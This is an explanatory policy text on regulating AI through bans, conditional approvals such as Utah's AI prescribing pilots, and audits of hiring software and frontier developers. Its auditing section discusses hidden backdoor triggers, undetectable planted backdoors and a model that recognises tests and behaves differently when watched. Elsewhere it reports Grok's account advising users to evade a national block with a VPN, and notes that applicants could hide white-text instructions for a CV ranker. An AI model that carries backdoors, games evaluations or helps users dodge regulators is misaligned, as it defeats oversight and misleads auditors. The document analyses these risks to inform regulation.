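In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the study with more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. A lawmaker therefore shouldn't assume from the first study's 50% figure that blocking a chatbot halves programmers' output. Both studies measured the effects of a short block on an early version of the technology, and neither measured the benefit to privacy.

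Italy used the same kind of order against the nudification tool Clothoff in October 2025, temporarily banning it from processing Italians' data with immediate effect (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025). OpenAI had a strong reason to comply and negotiate because it had a reputation and paying customers to protect. Such an order has less force against a company that is hard to find or doesn't care about its reputation. Australia had more success with a company it could identify. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that a British-based provider of three widely used nudification services withdrew from the country after Australia took action against it.

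Bans on facial recognition by American city police have a different weakness: officers can ask a colleague in another town to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin had received the results of at least 13 such searches from a neighbouring force after the city's 2020 ban. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match.

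San Francisco's lawmakers had anticipated that police might ask other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. Their 2019 ordinance forbids city departments to use facial recognition or any information obtained from it, except information they receive without asking. The officers' requests therefore broke the rule, and clearer drafting would not have stopped them. A requirement to log every request to another force, with an outside body checking the logs, might have stopped them. However, journalists found only a small number of these searches for two large cities over several years, though they may have missed others. The bans probably prevented many more searches than officers outsourced.

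Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 over its sexualised images, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to X, and objected that the company relied mainly on users to report abuse instead of preventing it. The blocks were easy to evade. The Guardian reported that Grok's account on X had called Malaysia's block "pretty lightweight" and recommended a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

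Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, once its regulator was satisfied that X had introduced the safeguards it wanted. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, when X had made written commitments, and warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations. Both bans therefore ended in conditional approval. They gave the two governments a way to make X negotiate, even though determined users could still reach Grok. The same approach would be much less effective against a nudification site that has no local business to lose and whose owner can reopen it at a new address the next day.

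## Approving a system for use under conditions

An approval rule makes a company accept conditions before it releases a system, whereas the blocks on Grok made X accept them only after users had made the images.

### The steps of an approval

Suppose a law required the vendor of the applicant-ranking software to get permission from an authority. The procedure would usually go like this:

1. The vendor applies, describing the ranker and its intended purpose, such as shortlisting applicants for office jobs in one country.
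2. It submits evidence, including test results, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the ranker in use.
3. The authority compares the evidence with the legal requirements and then approves the ranker, refuses it or approves it with conditions.
4. The conditions state who may use the ranker, where, on which inputs and with what permissions.
5. The approval expires after a few years unless the vendor shows that the ranker still meets the requirements.
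6. If the vendor changes the ranker significantly before then, it needs a new approval.

The last step is the hardest to apply to software. A drug can keep the same formula for decades, but a vendor may update a ranker every week. If every update needed a new approval, the vendor would put off even the updates that fix faults. If none did, employers would soon be using a product the authority had never examined.

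In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes recording each decision in a digitally signed certificate that names the permitted use, the conditions and the expiry date. An authority could revoke the certificate, and a hospital's computers could check it before running the system. The scoring rule behind the certificate is less convincing. A system has to reach a minimum on five scores, one of which is for its risk of harm, so a higher score on that scale presumably means a lower risk.

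### Who checks a high-risk system in the EU

In the EU's conformity assessment, the kind of system determines who makes the decision in step 3. Article 43 of the AI Act divides high-risk systems as follows:

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Any use on the Annex III list except biometrics, including the ranker | The provider |
| A biometric system whose provider has fully applied official standards or specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
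| Any other biometric system | An outside body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device | Usually the outside body that already checks the product |

A vendor that certifies its own ranker must confirm that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare its technical documentation with those requirements, and check that it designed the ranker as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the ranker in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to examine the ranker before the first employer uses it.

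An outside body, which the Act calls a "notified body", can examine the training data, run its own tests and, if these leave doubts, ask for access to the trained model. The vendor's own declaration has no expiry date, but a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, after which the body has to reassess the system.

The shortage of official standards affects these two groups differently. If it lasts, a company selling facial recognition will have no full set of standards to apply, so it will need an outside body to certify its system unless the Commission issues its own specifications. The vendor of the ranker can still certify its own system, but with less guidance on what counts as good enough.

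The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider can describe the expected changes in the original documentation, and changes within that plan don't require a new assessment. The vendor could therefore plan to retrain the ranker every month, and because it certifies its own system, nobody else has to agree that the plan is sensible.

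Self-certification is cheap and needs few officials, which matters when thousands of companies sell high-risk systems. Authorities can still inspect a system later and fine a provider that broke the rules. However, this comes too late for job applicants who missed out on interviews because a faulty system ranked them too low.

### Illegal until justified

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose a much stricter rule. They would treat algorithmic decisions as "illegal by default" until the company responsible has justified them, and would require a public authority to license the system before sale. The developer would have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. It would also have to publish the justification, or a summary, to help people challenge decisions. Under the final AI Act, the technical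 documentation remains confidential, although the EU database gives the public a short description of most high-risk systems.

Malgieri and Pasquale argue that acting late can itself hurt people. When Italy's data protection authority restricted the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had become attached to it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the restriction was justified, but point out that by then the authority could harm users whether it acted or not. Examining the product before release would have avoided this.

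Licensing would also let an authority allow one use of a technology and refuse another. Researchers have found that people who later searched for information on Parkinson's disease had slight tremors in their mouse movements. Malgieri and Pasquale would license doctors to use such signs for early diagnosis, but not companies that want to discriminate against people who may be ill. They also suggest that a government could license facial recognition for finding terrorists but not for catching speeding drivers. People who object to scanning everyone in public, whatever the purpose, would still prefer a ban.

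The burden of proof matters most when the evidence doesn't exist, such as evidence that the ranker picks the best applicants. Under the EU procedure, the vendor can document the tests it was able to run and start selling. If the ranker were illegal by default, the lack of evidence could keep it off the market, depending on how much proof the authority demanded. A strict authority would in effect ban every system whose accuracy nobody can measure. That may be right for software that claims to read personality, but it would also exclude a ranker that was fairer than the recruiters it replaced.

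The authority would also need enough staff to read the applications. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people, and charging fees to pay for the work. A system that ranks 2,000 applicants per vacancy would reach a million after 500 vacancies. They are less clear about how far licensing should eventually go. Some passages limit it to high-risk systems, while others extend it to any AI system, which would include spelling checkers. They also mention that a law might treat older systems as already licensed. The authority would then have fewer applications to read, but systems that already cause harm would stay in use.

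### Medical devices and planned changes

American law already requires official permission for many kinds of medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them by a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, often without a new clinical trial. This saves time, but after a long chain of such comparisons, a device can differ considerably from anything tested on patients. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

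In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The device looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs and gives a result without a specialist. In a study of 900 patients, it detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. It therefore missed about one case in eight, and the permitted use takes account of this. The device is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the disease and have not had certain eye treatments. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye doctor, and one with a negative result has another scan in 12 months. The second scan may detect disease that the first one missed, although disease that was hard to see in the first scan will probably still be hard to see.

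A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the method for testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

For example, the maker of an eye scanner might plan to support a second camera. The plan could require a test on 300 new patients and allow the release only if the software still detected at least 85% of cases. (These figures are invented.) A plan to diagnose a different disease would not qualify, because it would change the scanner's intended use. The European rule for planned changes resembles this one, except that the FDA has to agree to the plan, whereas the vendor of the ranker would only have to write one.

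### Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne in Utah. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It serves adults and does not treat severe acne.

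Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. It waived part of that requirement for the AI provider Nolla in a 12-month contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla may offer only the services in its written proposal, which can be amended only if all the parties sign. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The company also may not sell patients' data or imply that the state endorses its product.

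Utah says the agreement is not an approval of the technology, but it is conditional approval in the sense used here, because Nolla may prescribe in this way only while it keeps to the terms. The AI office can grant such an agreement only with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The state can also end an agreement at any time, according to the department's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*.

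Supervision loosens in three stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), is slightly different:

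| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Nolla's post, quoted by ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | One physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians do so independently |
| Second stage | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, every day | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Third stage | A physician reviews a sample every week | A physician reviews 10% every month, plus all side effects and all cases passed to a person |

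The accounts also differ on the size of the second stage. It runs up to the 500th patient in Bruce's account, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying it covers roughly the next 500. These differences affect patients because, with a monthly sample, the AI could repeat a mistake for weeks before a physician had a chance to see it.

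To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and what happened to them.

### What 100 and 500 clean cases would show

Suppose that no patient has a bad outcome. The formula for failure-free trials then gives these upper limits on the true failure rate:

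| Patients without a failure | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If Nolla later treated 10,000 people, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 60 failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means a cream that doesn't work or irritates the skin, but not if it means serious harm. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any of them.

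The table includes a row for 400 patients because physicians check the first 100 prescriptions before anyone receives them. If those first patients do well, the result reflects both the AI's prescriptions and the physicians' checks. To assess the AI alone in this first stage, the state has to count the prescriptions the physicians changed or rejected.

The 95% agreement target allows physicians to disagree with the AI on five of the first 100 patients. With five disagreements, the state could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true disagreement rate is below about 10%. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time has an 18% chance of meeting the target. Nolla has other evidence, including more than 10,000 earlier test cases and a reported agreement rate of over 96% with clinicians. But agreement can be misleading if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, or if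 the photographs don't show something that both the reviewer and the AI need to know.

The third stage is good at finding common errors but slow to find rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong. A random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Over three months, that chance rises to 79%. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it won't identify a patient who never needed acne treatment and has no side effects.

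The same calculation gives a more worrying result for an earlier pilot. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no failures among those 1,250 patients, the overall failure rate would be below 0.24% with 95% confidence. But if the patients were spread evenly across the drugs, there would be only six or seven for each, and the limit for any single drug would be about 37%. An authority could reasonably ask for separate evidence on the most dangerous drugs.

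Utah's medical licensing board complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state replied by letter the next day. The letter, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the recommendation. Hooper Lundy adds that the state had classed the incidents reported so far as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". The state included board members in planning the Nolla pilot, which suggests that the complaint had some effect.

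Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects to the staged design itself because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The stages are meant to make review episodic, because continuous review would use up the physicians' time that the AI is supposed to save. The objection is strongest when one stage produces too little evidence to justify the next, as would happen with a rarely prescribed drug.

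A state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review first. A company could meet every condition Utah set and still lack a federal permission it needs.

### Matching conditions to weaknesses

Conditions can make a fragile system acceptable, but only if they address the way it fails:

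| Condition | What it can compensate for | What it cannot compensate for |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower users or places | Unfamiliar inputs | Errors on ordinary inputs, or attackers among the permitted users |
| Limited permissions | The size of the harm from a wrong action | Harm from a wrong answer that people rely on |
| Human sign-off | Errors that a person can see and has time to correct | Errors that the person never sees or cannot recognise |
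| Fallback to a person | Difficult cases that the system or a fixed rule can detect | Confident mistakes, or too many difficult cases at once |

An authority worried that the ranker might misread foreign degrees could approve it only for applicants educated in one country. This would exclude many of the CVs that the ranker was likely to misread, but employers would need another way to consider everyone else. The limit would not prevent applicants from hiding instructions in white text, since those with local degrees could do this too. The authority would also have to check that employers kept to the limit.

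Limited permissions work well for AI agents. An agent that can read a calendar but not send money can't empty a bank account, even if an attacker takes control of it. Nolla's short list of skin treatments protects patients in a similar way, because the AI can't prescribe a dangerous pill by mistake. But if a patient has a different disease that looks like acne, even a safe cream could harm them by delaying the right treatment.

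The value of human sign-off, which lawmakers often treat as a general remedy, depends on what the reviewer sees and how much they have to review. The recruiter who approves the ranker's top 50 can remove a bad candidate but can't rescue a good one ranked 70th, because she never opens that CV. If the main worry is wrongful rejection, she should read a random sample of the 1,950 rejected applications instead. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a day may think about each one, but one who checks 500 will probably approve most of them at a glance.

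Regulators who require an AI system to hand patients over to a person also need to specify when it must do so. Utah has such rules for Legion, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. According to the state's Department of Commerce, Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. Letting patients ask is valuable because it doesn't depend on the AI detecting a problem.

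If a system relies on people for help, enough of them also have to be available. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met many dark traffic lights at once and sent the company's staff a surge of requests for confirmation. The delays left some cars stopped in the road. A fallback that works for one car an hour that needs help may fail when the same problem affects the whole fleet, so an authority should ask for a test of that case as well.

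None of these conditions would help much with an agent that behaves well only while it is being tested. Limited permissions would probably help the most of the four, because they don't depend on the agent's good behaviour, provided it can't bypass them.

### The dispute over frontier models

Operating conditions are harder to write for frontier models because they have many uses. In 2026, American policymakers argued over whether the government should approve such models at all.

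An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model before release. Officials can then test the model and warn its developer about what they find. But the developer does not need their approval, because it can decline to take part or release the model despite a warning.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing rules that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

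A power to block training addresses Korzekwa's point that a system can do harm before anyone sells it. But this power is weaker than licensing if a developer may proceed unless the government objects.

Critics at the American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute, two free-market think tanks, object that approval would create false assurance, favour established companies and invite political misuse.

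The concern about false assurance is well founded, because a pass is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would pass almost as often as a safe one. Official approval could still make customers less careful, and a developer could cite it in court after an accident. Regulators can limit the legal problem as Utah did, with an agreement that disclaims any endorsement of the product and keeps the company liable, but it is harder to stop people from assuming that an authorised product is safe.

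The objection that approval favors incumbents rests mostly on fixed costs. If an approval cost $20 million, it would add 2% to a $1 billion training run and 40% to a $50 million one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A law can reduce the burden on smaller companies by covering only the most expensive models, as proposals for frontier models are generally meant to do. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders would eventually cross the threshold and face a cost that the leaders could spread over far more customers.

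Officials could misuse an approval system politically by delaying a model whose answers they disliked and giving safety as the reason. They can already restrict a model without an approval law, as with the export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but routine approval would give them an opportunity with every release. Publishing specific criteria, rather than vague ones such as "aligned" or "trustworthy", would make misuse harder, as would a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to the courts.

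*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would accept approval rules for AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its trained parameters. Even if it did apply, they think the rules would probably survive, because developers would have procedural safeguards. But they think Congress would have to pass a new law, since courts would be unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an old one.

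Mark and Scher look to other industries for approval schemes that AI could follow. American regulators have traditionally required one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another to operate it. A similar system for AI could require separate permissions to train a model and to release it. Mark and Scher recognise that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI, but they also expect an approval scheme to be more agile than earlier ones, and they don't resolve this tension. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, and a developer may release several models in that time.

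### China's filing rule

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before they launch generative AI services that could influence public opinion. This covers many public chatbots. A filing rule normally requires a company only to submit information, but observers say this one has become a licence, because companies have to wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The regulator can therefore block a product by never replying, without giving a reason.

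A technical document from 2024 sets out pass marks for the assessment. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These numbers are clearer than anything in the EU AI Act, and the 5% limit discourages developers from making a model that refuses everything. But they are not very strict, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass.

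The unacceptable answers include incitement to overthrow the state as well as discrimination and violations of privacy, so the same procedure protects users and enforces political censorship. This supports the critics' warning about political misuse, but it doesn't show that an American approval law would be misused in the same way, because independent courts could overturn a refusal to approve a system.

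### The comparison with drug approval

People who want frontier models to require government approval often cite the FDA's control of new drugs as an example. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Without suitable experiments, officials would have little basis for granting or refusing the licence.

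Carpenter and Ezell find that the comparison between AI models and drugs fits badly in several places. A drug is a well-defined product, while a model may change after release as its developer updates it and other companies add tools or train it further. Drug regulators usually know what kinds of harm to look for, but AI may cause harms that nobody has thought of. A drug mostly endangers the people who take it, whereas a model can help one user harm thousands of others. Responsibility for a model may also be split among the laboratory, the vendor and the deployer, so it is less clear who should apply for approval.

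Approval under conditions suits Nolla's app much better than the general models that might power such an app, because the app has a stated use, a known group of patients and outcomes that physicians can check. Researchers running a clinical trial of a general model would have to choose which of its uses to test, and success in one would be little evidence of success in the others.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for frontier models, but they recommend first learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. The voluntary access in the June order could provide some of that experience, especially if officials record what they expect each model to do and compare it with what happens after release.

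## Auditing systems and their operators

Software that ranks job applicants could meet every requirement when an authority approves it and still go wrong a year later, after the vendor retrains it or recruiters find new ways to use it. Lawmakers often require regular audits when they want a product to stay on the market but don't trust its maker to monitor it.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the employer has used the ranker for a year and hires an auditor. The work would go roughly like this:

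1. The auditor fixes the criteria, for example that women must reach the top 50 at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men.
2. She sets the scope, such as one version of the ranker, used for office jobs between January and June.
3. The employer and the vendor give her access to what she needs, which might be past rankings, the software itself or the people who run it.
4. She runs tests. She might recalculate the selection rates, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and ask recruiters how often they overrule the ranking.
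5. She writes down her finding, the evidence for it and anything she could not check.
6. Somebody publishes the report, or part of it.
7. The finding has a consequence, such as a repair, a fine or an order to stop using the ranker.

The choice of criteria and scope can decide an audit's result before any testing starts. An employer that writes its own criteria can choose ones it already meets, and an auditor who examines only the software won't learn that recruiters skip every candidate over 50. If only the employer sees the report and a bad finding has no consequences, even a thorough audit does little for rejected applicants.

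### Auditing behaviour and auditing procedures

An auditor can examine how a CV-ranking system behaves by feeding it CVs and looking at the rankings. She can also examine how the companies behind it work, for example by asking who approves each of the vendor's updates, reading the vendor's complaints log and checking whether anyone investigated the complaints.

An audit of behaviour misses whatever the tests left out and whatever changes afterwards. If the vendor retrains the ranker every month, a March audit covers software that employers stop using in April. An audit of procedures handles change better, because a good process for checking updates should catch next month's faults too. But a company can follow its procedures and still sell a bad product, especially if the procedures it wrote are undemanding.

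Procedures matter more for frontier models, because no sample of answers could represent all their uses. Some risks also do not depend on the model's behaviour. For example, questioning a model would not show whether a thief could copy its parameters from the company's servers.

Financial auditors face the same choice and often do both. At large listed companies in the United States, they give one opinion on the accounts and another on the internal controls that are supposed to keep the accounts accurate.

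### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. The last column of this table uses their distinctions to show what an auditor can conclude.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read the answers | That a fault exists, if a test finds it |
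| Some internals ("grey-box") | Also see, for example, how probable the model rated other answers | How close the model came to answering differently |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Read the parameters, trace activity inside the model and retrain it | What the model could do after an attack or retraining, and sometimes why it fails |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read training records and internal test results, and interview employees | Whether the company's own tests were sound, and what it knew |

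Access to documents and staff supplements the other kinds of access rather than being a level above them, since an auditor could have every document but no way to run the model.

Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases. An auditor who can only send inputs would need more than 340,000 years to try them all at a million a day. With full access to the model, she can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards bad behaviour, and use them to guide her search.

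Even full access to a model may not let an auditor detect sabotage. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a saboteur can give some simple kinds of model a hidden trigger that nobody can efficiently detect, even by inspecting the parameters. In such cases, records of who handled the training data might be more useful to an auditor than the model itself.

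Internal access also helps when a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. An outside auditor who could only read the model's answers could not have run this experiment.

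Companies object that giving auditors access to a model's internals makes the model easier to steal. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their tests without handing over the parameters, and that contracts can add legal penalties for leaks. These measures deal with most of the risk of copying. But the company controls the interface, so auditors who use it have to trust that it connects them to the model that customers use.

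In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much auditors must trust the company they audit. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them, much as outside testers do now. At level 2, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them, and their findings would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

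These levels measure how confident we can be in an audit's finding, not how safe the system is, so a level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model is dangerous.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Auditing a tool that ranks job applicants requires much less access than auditing a frontier model. An auditor with past rankings and the applicants' sex and race can calculate whether some groups do worse. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission this calculation. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

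The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. She does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In this invented example, the ranker picks 50 of the 2,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | In the top 50 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
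| All women | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| All white applicants | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| All Black applicants | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| White men | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 1.00 |

The ranker looks perfectly even when results are compared by sex alone or race alone, but white women and Black men reach the top 50 only two-thirds as often as the other groups. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

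The figure of 0.67 could also be due to chance. If the ranker treated white men and white women identically, one group would still get at least five more places than the other in about four vacancies out of ten. If ten such vacancies led to 150 white men and 100 white women being selected, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The law requires the ratios but not a test of whether chance could explain them, so readers have to judge from the raw numbers.

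For software that gives applicants a score, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, but 45 of the top 50 are men. The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sexes, although a recruiter who reads only the top 50 will see five women.

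The law doesn't require an auditor to check for bias by age or disability, or to find out whether the ranker picks good employees.

### Why so few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

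The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to post. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer with the ranker could decide that its recruiters "consider" the ranking among other things, and conclude that it needs no audit. It doesn't have to report this conclusion to anyone. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

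Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some employers had paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, not posted it. The advice is understandable, because a published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so if the city notices, a month without posting the audit could cost the employer about $44,000.

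In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces its rules on AI hiring tools. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints, and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

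Relying on complaints works better for restaurants with rats than for software that ranks job applicants, because few rejected applicants know that the employer had to notify them about the software.

Better enforcement would help, but the design of Local Law 144 has two faults. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and it sets no consequence for a bad audit result. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.30 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A city could fix the first fault by requiring every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such software and explaining any exemption it claims. It could fix the second by requiring employers to explain or correct a low ratio before the next audit, provided the ratio is based on enough applicants to rule out chance.

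### Two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal for auditing AI developers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Trahan's press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases, seven weeks of revisions narrowed the limits on state law and sharpened the auditing rules.

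The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It contains two kinds of audit:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
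| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce |
| What it examines | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's handling of risk are good enough |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The largest developers need both, and separating them makes sense because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The verifier must also examine risks from models that a developer uses only internally, which EU rules often leave out.

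Verifiers get "reasonably necessary" access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must describe any material limits on that access in their reports. The bill doesn't specify whether they may retrain a model or trace its internal activity. A developer and a verifier could easily disagree about that, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

The audit requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would need neither audit, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country. The Department of Commerce may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't widen coverage if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train.

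The standard for verification is also hard to apply. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and thinks it might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the probability of disaster is 1%, because the expected loss is $100 billion, but fails if it is 3%, because the expected loss is $300 billion. Nobody can currently tell those two levels of risk apart. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model.

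### What follows a bad report

The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it from the government. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it considers that adequate.

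A developer that refuses access or fails to publish can be fined up to $1 million a day. A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, which is about 7% of annual revenue for a company just above the $5 billion threshold but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so a bad compliance audit could lead to a penalty.

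A bad verification report has a weaker effect. The bill sets no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction, although regulations might require some corrections. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. If a developer's safeguards are inadequate but catastrophe is not imminent, the developer would mainly face publicity and pressure from officials. This is still much stronger than Local Law 144, because the government receives every report.

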